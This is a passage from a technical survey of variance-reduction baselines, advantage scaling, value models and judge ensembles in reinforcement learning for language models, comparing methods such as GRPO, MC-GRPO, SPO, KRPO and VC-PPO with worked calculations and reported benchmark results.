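During training, gradient variance was 11.2% to 67.1% lower than with RLOO. With four responses, even using V itself as the baseline would reduce variance by only about 25% for a given policy, so the largest of these reductions probably include an indirect effect. Once two runs diverge, their gradient variances come from different policies, and a policy that has become more certain has less variance under any baseline.

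The estimated λ fell during training, as the policy's results became more consistent, and was smaller for training sets that mixed very easy and very hard puzzles. Shrinkage reduced gradient variance by 14.7% and 11.8% on two puzzle types with similar pass rates, but by only 5.3% on an even mixture of the two. The best λ still stayed near 0.4.

### Subgroup baselines

Prompts are not the only level at which rewards differ. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had the model write four solution strategies for each problem and then sampled eight responses under each strategy. Success rates for a single problem could range from 0 to 0.75 depending on the strategy. They changed the baseline for each subgroup to

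group mean + τ × (subgroup mean − group mean)

At τ = 0 the baseline is the ordinary group mean, and at τ = 1 it is the subgroup mean. A negative τ moves the baseline away from the subgroup mean, which gives every response under a successful strategy extra credit. Zhou and colleagues found that τ = −0.3 did slightly better than τ = 0.3. On Qwen3-8B-Base, τ = −0.3 raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 65.6 to 69.1, while τ = 0.3 raised it to 66.4. At τ = −0.7, seven of the eight scores were lower than at τ = 0.

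Their explanation is that a negative τ steers the policy toward better strategies. The baseline theorem makes this doubtful. Training does not optimise the strategies, so each one is effectively part of the prompt. As long as the trainer computes log-probabilities with the strategy in the context, the score function averages to zero under each strategy, and extra credit for a whole subgroup does not change the expected gradient. Apart from small own-reward terms and the division by the standard deviation, τ should affect only the variance. A positive τ would then be the natural choice, for the same reason that shrinkage favours a prompt's own mean when prompts differ.

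The practical benefit is also uncertain. Plain GRPO, without any strategies, scored 66.8 in the AIME 2024 comparison above, and on Olmo3-7B-Base it had higher pass@1 than either subgroup baseline on all four benchmarks.

### Medians and quantiles

A mean is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a reward model gives five responses scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and, by mistake, 3.0. The mean is 0.88, so the four sensibly scored responses all receive negative advantages. With the median of 0.4 as the baseline, the response that scored 0.5 receives a small positive advantage.

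In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) calls such reversals sign flips. To measure them, Kim compared the sign of each advantage in small groups with its sign when the baseline came from 128 responses. Flips were most frequent in groups of two or four responses, and a median baseline reduced them. Kim also reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs rose.

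MC-GRPO samples one more response than usual, so the group has an odd size and a unique middle reward. It subtracts the median from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. The response at the median has zero advantage, so the trainer skips it when computing gradients. Qwen3-1.7B obtained the following accuracies on GSM8K.

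| Responses in the update | GRPO | GRPO with one extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The middle column shows that the extra response alone does not explain the gains. (Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether MC-GRPO sampled three or four responses in the first row.) The comparison changes both the centre and the scale, but Dr. GRPO, which does not use scaling, also improved when Kim replaced its mean with a median, from 83.24 to 86.35 with four responses.

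A median baseline keeps an outlier from distorting the other responses' advantages, but the outlier's own advantage still affects the policy update. In the example with the mistaken score of 3.0, that response's advantage before scaling rises from 2.12 with the mean to 2.6 with the median. Scaling widens the gap much further, because GRPO would divide by the standard deviation of 1.06 and get an advantage of 2.0, while MC-GRPO would divide by the median absolute deviation of 0.1 and get 26.

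With rewards of 0 and 1, a single verifier error can switch the median between 0 and 1. In a group of nine with four responses marked correct, the median is 0, so those four get an advantage of 1 and the other five get 0. If a fifth response is marked correct, the median becomes 1, so the five marked correct get 0 and the other four get −1. In both cases, more than half of the rewards equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is 0 and MC-GRPO's formula divides only by the small constant that prevents division by zero.

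Binary rewards also remove the reason for using a median. The mean of zeros and ones is always between 0 and 1, so it cannot give a correct response a negative advantage or a wrong one a positive advantage. On hard problems, such as those with a 30% success rate, the median is usually 0, which is equivalent to having no baseline and so does not reduce variance.

Kim nevertheless reports gains of 2 to 5 points on MATH-500 with small groups. The accuracy reward there has only two levels, so fewer sign flips cannot explain the gains unless a separate formatting reward varied enough to matter. One possible cause is that the reward gradient grows relative to the drift penalty. For binary rewards and no scaling, replacing the mean of two responses with the median of three makes the expected reward gradient between 1.5 and 3 times as large without changing the penalty.

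Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the jump deliberately in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They replace GRPO's group mean with the K-quantile, the smallest reward for which at least a fraction K of the group's rewards are at or below it. For binary rewards, the baseline is 0 when the group's success rate is at most 1 − K and 1 when it is higher. With K = 0.4 and eight responses, the baseline is 0 for up to four correct answers and 1 for five or more. Training therefore reinforces only the correct responses on hard prompts, where the baseline is 0, and discourages only the incorrect ones on easy prompts, where it is 1. About 80% of responses receive no update because their reward equals the baseline.

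Wu and colleagues aim to control entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. In their runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, entropy rose sharply early in training, mostly because of responses with negative advantages, and accuracy later stalled. They prove that, to first order, a higher baseline leads to higher entropy after one update. Among baselines between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 therefore gives the lowest entropy and a baseline of 1 the highest. This fits the bandit results of Chung and colleagues, in which low baselines made the policy commit early. With the quantile baseline, Wu and colleagues report higher pass@1 on competition mathematics and similar pass@16. Their argument for the quantile concerns exploration, so it does not show that a quantile is a better estimate of V or a defence against verifier errors.

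### Dividing by the group standard deviation

As an earlier example showed, GRPO magnifies the advantage of a lone accepted response by dividing it by the group's standard deviation. The advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65 in a group of eight, and to √(G − 1) in a group of size G.

If the policy cannot solve a problem and the verifier has ρ₊ = 0.05, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of eight wrong responses is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. When it accepts any, it usually accepts exactly one. The next table shows, for several rules, the advantage of that one false positive and the advantage of an accepted response when half the group passes. For the batch-wide rule, the average within-prompt variance is 0.15.

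| Rule | Lone accepted response | Each of the seven rejected | Accepted response when four of eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| Group mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 2.4 | −0.35 | 1.4 |
| Group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| Group mean, divided by the group's mean reward | 7.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
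| 0.4-quantile, divided by the group's standard deviation | 3.02 | 0 | 2.00 |

The overall scale matters little because the learning rate can compensate for it, so the comparison between the second and fourth columns matters more. Without division, or with division by a number shared across the batch, the lone false positive counts 1.75 times as much as an accepted response in the evenly split group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the ratio to 2.65. It also gives every group with unequal rewards the same mean squared advantage, so a group whose rewards differ only because of a verifier error carries as much weight as an informative one. The hopeless problem's contribution to gradient noise rises from 19% to 34% of the contribution from a problem that the policy solves half the time.

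These updates average out if the verifier's mistakes are random. If the mistakes depend on some feature of the text, the updates add up, and no correct response in the group offsets them.

Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when the successes are real. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods by a weight w(p) that multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate p. Plain REINFORCE has a weight of 1. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a prompt with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as one with 50%. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead, as in the fourth row of the table. Its weight approaches 1/p, so the 5% prompt counts 10 times as much. This amounts to maximising the logarithm of the success rate, and the paper reports large gains over GRPO. However,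 a false positive on a prompt the model cannot solve gets the same weight as a rare real success, so the method depends heavily on a verifier with very few false positives.

Wu and colleagues apply GRPO's weight, √(p(1 − p)), to the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses. The gradient of p is that difference multiplied by p(1 − p), so their description is equivalent to weighting the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This second weight is large for hard prompts, even though √(p(1 − p)) is small for them.

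With continuous rewards, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise in another way. If eight responses are equally good and their rewards differ only by tiny reward-model errors, the standard deviation is also tiny, and dividing by it turns those errors into advantages of ordinary size. The multiplier explodes, but no standardised advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so the advantages themselves do not explode, contrary to what Hu and colleagues write.

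### Dropping or replacing the division

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. *Shrinking the Variance* cites a finding from the Dr. GRPO work that this division biases the objective without improving results. "Bias" here means the change in prompt weights. A trainer who wants to maximise average reward should avoid this bias, but one who wants to emphasise hard prompts may accept it.

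Hu and colleagues prefer to divide by a batch-wide standard deviation. Their variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean first, so it keeps a separate baseline for every prompt but gives all prompts the same scale. According to the *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library, the library's GRPO trainer with batch scaling uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards, while its REINFORCE++ option uses that of the centred rewards. The raw-reward standard deviation is larger because it includes differences between prompts. Dividing by it makes the updates smaller but does not change the balance between prompts within a batch.

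In an experiment where Qwen2.5-7B solved mathematics problems with Python, this variant averaged 24.10 across the benchmarks, compared with 22.58 for GRPO and 21.85 for PPO. It also used a different drift penalty from GRPO's, so the scaling may not account for the whole difference. The ScaleRL study provides stronger support, having compared ways of estimating the advantage in experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues report that it found batch-wide scaling slightly better than group scaling, while *Shrinking the Variance* cites it as recommending no scaling at all. Neither description supports dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

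### Are group-relative advantages biased by difficulty?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that subtracting the group mean biases advantage estimates on hard and easy prompts. They compare the advantage r − group mean with the ideal advantage r − V for rewards of 0 and 1. They note that the difference averages to zero over all groups for every prompt. Their result concerns only mixed groups, which have at least one success and one failure, because all other groups produce no update.

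For a prompt with a 10% success rate, every response fails in 43% of groups of eight. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 17.6%, so their mean reward is too high by 0.076 on average, and their advantages are too low by the same amount. A correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the ideal 0.90, and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, the errors are reversed, so a correct response gets 0.17 instead of 0.10 and a wrong one gets −0.79 instead of −0.90. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from successes on hard prompts and is penalised too weakly for failures on easy ones.

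This applies to individual advantages in selected groups and does not mean that hard prompts receive too small a gradient. Groups without a success contribute nothing, so the mixed groups provide the prompt's entire expected gradient. In the example, the average update from a mixed group is (7/8)/0.57 ≈ 1.54 times the true gradient, compared with 0.88 times for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Over all groups, both prompts receive exactly 7/8 of their true gradient, so difficulty does not distort the balance between prompts before any division by the standard deviation. The factor of 7/8 comes from including a response's own reward in the baseline, which is also why the correct response gets an advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90.

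One remedy, HA-DW, multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how the group's success rate compares with a running average for the whole policy. If that average is 50% and one of eight responses succeeds, HA-DW multiplies the success's advantage by e^0.375 ≈ 1.45 and each failure's by e^−0.375 ≈ 0.69, up to a constant factor. On easy prompts, it amplifies the advantages of failures and shrinks those of successes.

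HA-DW raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and most of the gain on MATH-500 came from its harder problems. The expected gradient had no difficulty bias to correct, so the results are better evidence for giving rare successes more weight, as MaxRL does, than for correcting a bias. Like MaxRL, HA-DW also risks amplifying false positives. If the only success in a group of eight responses is a false positive, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, and HA-DW would raise this to 3.85.

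## Estimating the baseline from past rewards or a value model

A group mean is computed only from a prompt's current rewards, even if the same prompt has come up before. A trainer can instead reuse past rewards, either by storing an average for each prompt or by training a second network to predict rewards. Using more rewards reduces sampling noise in the estimate, but the older rewards came from earlier versions of the policy, so the estimate lags behind as the policy changes.

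### Noise against lag

The simplest form of memory is a running average. After each visit to a prompt, the trainer moves the stored baseline b a fraction a of the way toward the new reward:

b ← b + a(r − b)

Suppose that rewards have variance σ² and that V rises by d between visits. Each update multiplies the baseline's old variance by (1 − a)² and adds a²σ², so the variance settles where v = (1 − a)²v + a²σ², which gives v = σ²a/(2 − a). The average gap between V and the baseline shrinks by a factor of 1 − a with each update and then grows by d, so it settles at d/a. The mean squared error is therefore

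σ²a/(2 − a) + (d/a)²

For σ² = 0.2:

| Update rate a | Sampling noise | Total error, d = 0.02 | Total error, d = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.165 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.067 |

With d = 0.02, an update rate of 0.2 is close to optimal and gives the running average an error of 0.032. A leave-one-out mean of seven responses has a slightly lower error, 0.029, but it needs a group of eight responses per visit, while the running average needs only one.

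A baseline estimated from past rewards lags behind the policy, so it is too low while the policy improves and too high while it gets worse. Neither error changes the expected gradient in on-policy training, but in off-policy training a baseline that is too low is safer than one that is too high, for reasons explained later.

Random verifier errors make past rewards more useful for estimating the baseline, because they shrink the drift in V by the signal factor κ. Suppose a policy solves a problem 28% of the time and improves by two percentage points per visit. With the strict verifier from earlier sections (ρ₊ = 0.05, ρ₋ = 0.40), the reward variance is 0.16 and the drift per visit, d, is only 0.011. The running average with a = 0.2 has an error of 0.021, compared with 0.023 for the leave-one-out mean.

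If the trainer updates the baseline before subtracting it, the advantage becomes (1 − a)(r − b), the same shrinkage that a group mean causes. *PSPO* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this order with a running average of each prompt's group means. The printed update rate is 0.99, which puts 99% of the weight on the current group and only 1% on earlier ones. Smoothing the mean and standard deviation this way changed average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by −1.2 to +4.2 points relative to GRPO, depending on the model.

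### Single-stream Policy Optimization

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), keep a running average for every prompt and sample only one response per prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, their tracker stores two numbers, α and β, which serve as counts of past successes and failures. The baseline is α/(α + β). In their main experiment, training proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the initial policy answers every prompt eight times. If two answers are right, the trainer sets α = 2 and β = 6, for a baseline of 0.25.
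2. At each step, the trainer draws 2,048 prompts, favouring those with a baseline near 0.5, and samples one response to each.
3. It subtracts the stored baseline from the reward. A correct response to the example prompt has an advantage of 0.75.
4. It then multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor ρ and adds the new result. With ρ = 0.875, α becomes 2.75 and β becomes 5.25, so the next baseline is 0.34.
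5. It subtracts the batch's mean advantage, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

The forgetting factor ρ depends on how much the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt. It is calculated as ρ = 2^(−D/D_half) and limited to between 0.875 and 0.96. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies (a measure of how much two distributions differ), and D_half is the divergence at which old counts lose half their weight.

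When ρ is constant, the tracker becomes a running average with a = 1 − ρ, so a lies between 0.04 and 0.125. If V did not change, this baseline would be as accurate as the mean of 15 to 49 responses, but when V drifts, the baseline lags by the amount V changes over 8 to 25 visits. Step 5 removes part of this lag by subtracting the batch's mean advantage. If the policy improves at a similar rate on all prompts, all the baselines are too low by a similar amount, and the subtraction cancels this shared error.

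Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with access to Python, using the same number of responses per step for both methods.

| Average over five competitions | Before RL | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 48.1 | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer among 32 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |

Single responses were about equally accurate under SPO and GRPO, and GRPO did better on two of the five competitions. SPO's gain in majority voting was larger and appeared on all five. SPO also differs from GRPO in how it chooses prompts and scales advantages, so the baseline may not be responsible for the gain.

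A smaller ablation better isolates the tracker's effect. Xu and Ding removed the tracker but still subtracted the batch's mean reward, so the ablation compares a per-prompt baseline with the batch mean used in REINFORCE++. Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped substantially without the tracker. Starting the tracker without the eight initial responses made early training unstable and lowered the final accuracy.

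Their theoretical case against groups is weaker. They estimate that GRPO's gradient variance is nearly twice SPO's on prompts with a success rate of 10% or 90%, mainly because they count groups with identical rewards as lost data, but those groups also add no variance. As calculated earlier, replacing a leave-one-out mean with a perfect baseline reduces the variance by only one eighth in groups of eight.

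SPO's practical advantage is that no response has to wait for the rest of its group. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven durations, collecting 24 responses took 112 seconds with SPO and 486 seconds with groups, a 4.35-fold speed-up. But the simulation started 48 responses and kept the 24 that finished first. Doing this in training would favour quick responses, so the batch would no longer be a fair sample from the policy.

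### Kalman-filter baselines

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It is a running average that sets its own update rate. The filter stores an estimate x and a variance P that expresses how uncertain x is. For each new reward r, it performs these steps:

1. Add the process noise Q to P, to allow for drift since the last measurement.
2. Compute the gain K = P/(P + R), where R is the assumed variance of a single reward.
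3. Move x to x + K(r − x).
4. Multiply P by 1 − K.

*Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces GRPO's group statistics with the filter. Its method, KRPO, sets Q = 0.00001 and R = 0.01 and divides each advantage r − x by √P. KRPO resets the filter for every prompt and runs it over the 12 rewards of a single group, so the baseline uses no rewards from earlier steps. If the filter kept its state between visits, the gain would settle at about 0.03, and the baseline would draw on many past rewards.

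With a large initial uncertainty, the gains within a group are close to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. So, as the equations are written, the baseline for each response is nearly the plain mean of the rewards up to and including its own. The first response gets an advantage of about zero, and the baseline for the second depends on only one other reward. On average, this baseline is less accurate than the full group mean.

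Dividing by √P makes a bigger difference. P depends on Q, R and the number of rewards processed, but not on the rewards' values. The division multiplies the second response's advantage by about 14 and the twelfth's by about 34, whereas GRPO multiplies advantages by 2 when half the group's responses are correct. KRPO therefore makes the reward gradient much stronger relative to the drift penalty than GRPO does.

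After training on OpenMathInstruct problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had reported scores of 51.9% on the hard subset with KRPO and 34.0% with GRPO. On hard arithmetic, the scores were 20.9% and 18.6%. Since the filter does not estimate V better than the group mean, the change in the scale of the advantages more likely caused the gains. A GRPO run with advantages multiplied by a constant greater than one would test this.

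Other methods use the same filter for different purposes. *K-Score* (2026) smooths returns or advantages over time in classic control problems and reports faster convergence on CartPole and LunarLander. *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (2026) smooths the importance ratios of successive tokens without changing the baseline.

### The value model in PPO

PPO trains a value model, or critic, to minimise the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target. In the simplest case, the target for every token is the reward the response received.

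A value model trained this way learns the average target over contexts it cannot tell apart. It therefore pools rewards from similar prompts and earlier training steps, so random scoring errors partly cancel, and it can make predictions for prompts it has never seen. But all the tokens in a response share one reward, so a scoring error on a 5,000-token response puts the same error into 5,000 training targets.

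The prediction can also change partway through a response. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, so that rewards have variance 0.25. If a value model predicts a success probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 by the middle of a response, and those predictions are accurate, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A single baseline for the whole prompt cannot reduce the variance this way. The prediction is still a valid baseline because it depends only on the text before the token being evaluated.

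PPO usually combines the predictions through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let V̂(t) be the prediction just before token t and r(t) the reward paid at that token, which is zero except at the end. Leaving out discounting:

δ(t) = r(t) + V̂(t + 1) − V̂(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t + 1) + λ²δ(t + 2) + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V̂(t). The value model serves only as a baseline, so its errors do not bias the gradient. With λ = 0, the advantage of every token but the last is the change in predicted reward from one token to the next. Using predictions in place of the reward reduces variance, but errors in them can bias the gradient. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier.

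The value model learns to predict observed rewards, so its predictions include systematic reward error. Subtracting them removes error shared by all responses to a prompt, as subtracting a group mean does, but not error tied to a feature of the response. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts any response containing a certain phrase, a well-fitted value model predicts about 0.17 before the phrase and 1 after it. With λ = 0, the token that completes the phrase gets an advantage of about 0.83, so training reinforces the exploit at that exact token.

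### Failure on long responses

PPO can fail badly when responses contain long chains of reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and found that its responses quickly got shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two problems with the value model.

Some of the value model's error comes from how it is initialised. Trainers often start it from a reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses and gives incomplete text low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as the response nears completion, and early tokens receive advantages that are too high.

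A shift that depended only on a token's position would average out on-policy, like any baseline, except probably in the choice to stop. If a response ends early, the advantage of stopping includes the whole difference between its reward and the low prediction. If it continues, the advantage with a λ of 0.95 includes only the part of that difference that disappears over the next few dozen tokens, so stopping looks better than it is.

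The other problem is that when λ is below 1, the training target for an early token consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions at later tokens, so the actual reward has little effect on it.

Their remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy. During reinforcement learning it uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. These are the results with responses limited to 8,000 tokens:

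| Method | λ for the policy | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |

VC-PPO scored lower than GRPO with λ = 1, where the value model is only a baseline. It overtook GRPO only when the value model's predictions also replaced part of the reward. The improvement therefore seems to come from assigning credit to individual tokens, which a better estimate of V for the whole prompt would not do.

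When λ is below 1, the advantage includes value predictions made after the token. These depend on the token, so their errors bias the gradient, as in the collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed. They also argue that any value function can be combined with any λ without adding bias, but their derivation justifies dropping only V̂(t), the prediction made before the token.

### Training the value model on noisy rewards

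*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) adds two components to PPO to make the value model resistant to noise. The first is an information bottleneck, which passes the value model's internal representation through a random code and penalises the code for carrying more information about the input than the prediction needs. The second is a pair of auxiliary losses, computed with a frozen language-model output layer, which train the value model to stay certain about the text at difficult tokens. These components are meant to make the value model predict from the meaning of the text and ignore incidental features that correlate with noisy rewards.

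For mathematics and science questions, the label was the policy's own majority answer, which is sometimes wrong. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Policy | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.37 | 20.60 | 14.41 | 23.65 | 25.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.64 | 34.55 | 35.19 | 36.59 | 38.14 |

Both models scored lower after standard PPO than before training, so an ordinary value model did not protect against wrong labels. Dr. GRPO, which has no value model, came within 1.6 points of VRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gap comes from AIME 2024, where VRPO solved the equivalent of three more problems out of 30; both methods average 25.4 on the other six benchmarks.

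The effect was much larger in the dialogue experiment, where the learned reward model gave higher scores to long answers. Under PPO and GRPO, responses kept getting longer, and final average performance fell to 40% and 36%, respectively. Under VRPO, response length stayed steady and final average performance was 84%.

A better baseline cannot explain this, because no baseline removes an error tied to length. But with λ below 1, the value model's predictions replace much of the reward. If the bottleneck stops the value model from learning that longer answers get higher rewards, the policy receives less credit for adding words. VRPO would then be filtering the reward by deliberately accepting bias, and it would also remove any genuine reason to prefer longer answers. Training the policy with λ = 1 would test this explanation, because the protection should then disappear. The team used its own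 dialogue data, so there is no independent comparison.

### Detecting a value model that adds noise

A trainer can check whether the value model helps by computing its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(r − V̂)/Var(r)

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, rewrite this in terms of three variances. Let B be the variance of the true expected reward across contexts, C the variance of the value model's errors, and N the variance of the reward around its expectation. Then

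EV = (B − C)/(B + N)

A positive EV means the predictions reduce variance compared with a constant baseline, and a negative EV means they increase it. Random reward noise raises N, which pulls EV toward zero without changing its sign. If B = 0.05 and N = 0.15, even a perfect value model has an EV of only 0.25, so a model with a low positive EV can still be useful. EV also ignores any constant offset in the predictions, because it measures variance rather than squared error.

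EVPO uses the value model as the baseline when EV is positive and the mean reward of the batch otherwise. Pan and colleagues prove that this never gives a higher advantage variance than the better of the two baselines. The proof assumes that the sign of EV is known, but EVPO estimates it from a limited number of responses.

They tested EVPO on two grid puzzles, a simulated shop and competition mathematics. The table gives each method's best success rate during training.

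| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.379 |
| PPO | 0.314 | 0.611 | 0.252 | 0.373 |
| EVPO | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.303 | 0.416 |

In Sokoban, the explained variance of PPO's value model stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. Using the batch mean as the baseline for the first 50 steps, or training the value model alone for 200 steps beforehand, made learning faster and steadier. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to a fully trained value model on FrozenLake, performance fell as the noise increased. This supports their view that poor predictions cause poor training rather than merely result from it.

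### When a fresh group is not the best choice

Whether a running average is more accurate than a leave-one-out mean depends on the group size and on how far V drifts between visits. For σ² = 0.2, the next table gives the largest drift at which a running average with the best update rate is at least as accurate as the leave-one-out mean.

| Group size | Largest drift in V per visit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
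| 4 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.006 |

With two responses per prompt, a tracker that estimates the baseline from past rewards does better than an estimate from the current responses at almost any realistic rate of change in the expected reward. With 16, the tracker does better only if the expected reward moves by less than a percentage point between visits to the prompt. Because the relevant drift is per visit rather than per training step, a tracker works much better with a small set of prompts that come up often than with a large set that the policy sees once or twice. A tracker has no data on a prompt's first visit unless the trainer generates extra responses in advance, as SPO does.

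A value model does not need repeated prompts, because it generalises from similar ones. It helps most when a task takes many steps and the chance of success changes visibly along the way. Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since PPO clearly beat GRPO on all three multi-turn tasks and roughly matched it on mathematics. However, a value model is a second network, often as large as the policy, and its predictions are better than a simple average only once it has been trained well.

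## Averaging repeated scores and reward-model ensembles

Even an exact baseline would remove only 1/G of the gradient variance. To reduce the error in each response's own reward, a trainer can average several scores for every response, either from one scorer or from different ones. With several scorers, the trainer can also take the lowest score or penalize disagreement, so that the policy gains little by exploiting one scorer's errors, or send doubtful cases to a more accurate and more expensive judge.

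### The effective number of scorers

Suppose M scorers rate the same response. Each makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of cσ², so the variance of the mean error is

(Mσ² + M(M − 1)cσ²)/M² = σ²(1 + (M − 1)c)/M

Independent scorers would give σ²/M. Dividing σ² by the actual variance therefore gives the number of independent scorers that would do equally well:

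effective number = M/(1 + (M − 1)c)

However many scorers there are, this number cannot exceed 1/c.

| Scorers | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2.27 |

The last column matches a measurement in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. The equivalent number was 2.2 to 2.5 on three datasets about whether one sentence follows from others or best explains them.

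The panel's majority vote on RewardBench was right 92.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.5% for independent judges of the same quality. The best single judge reached 95.5%, although identifying it requires knowing the right answers. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations for product data and found a correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. Family made less difference in Kohli's panel, where same-family pairs were only 0.05 to 0.11 more correlated than other pairs. The two studies also reached different conclusions about whether panels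 are worthwhile, since the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed all its members.

Neither study trained a policy on the panel's verdicts. For training, the relevant correlation is between errors on different responses to the same prompt, after the baseline removes what those responses share. RewardBench is the closest guide, because anything a judge adds to both scores in a pair cancels in the comparison.

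Scoring a response again with the same model helps only if the score can change. A rule-based checker or an ordinary reward model returns the same number every time, so c = 1 and the second score adds no information. A language-model judge that samples its reasoning can give different verdicts, but averaging them reduces only the noise from sampling.

### Score again or sample more responses?

The money for extra scores could also pay for extra responses. Let g be the cost of generating a response and computing its gradient, and s the cost of scoring it once. As before, σ_r² is the variance of the intended reward and σ_ε² that of a single score's error. With M independent scores, a response costs g + Ms and its reward has variance σ_r² + σ_ε²/M. A fixed budget buys a number of responses proportional to 1/(g + Ms), so the variance of the batch's gradient is proportional to

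(σ_r² + σ_ε²/M)(g + Ms)

After multiplying out, only the terms σ_r² s M and σ_ε² g/M depend on M. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

M = √(σ_ε² g/(σ_r² s))

If the two variances are equal and generation takes four times as much compute as scoring, the best number of scores is 2. The next table shows the product above for this case, with σ_r² = σ_ε² = s = 1.

| Scores per response | Cost per response | Variance at fixed budget, c = 0 | Variance at fixed budget, c = 0.44 |
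|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

Even with independent errors, a second score reduces the variance by only 10%. With the correlation that Kohli measured, it increases the variance, and the trainer should buy more responses instead. The shared part of the error, cσ_ε², behaves like σ_r² in this calculation, since extra scores do not reduce it. The optimum becomes

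M = √((1 − c)σ_ε² g/((σ_r² + cσ_ε²)s))

which is 1.25 in the example. At c = 0.44, a second score is worthwhile only if generation costs more than 5.1 times as much as scoring. This could be the case when the policy spends many steps using tools and a small model grades the result. It is unlikely when the judge writes out long reasoning of its own.

The calculation assumes that fresh responses are always available and equally useful. If a response requires a slow experiment or a human participant, g is very large and repeated scoring becomes more worthwhile. At g = 100s and c = 0.44, six scores per response reduce the variance by about 20%, and no number of scores could reduce it by more than 28%.

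### Minimum scores and spread penalties

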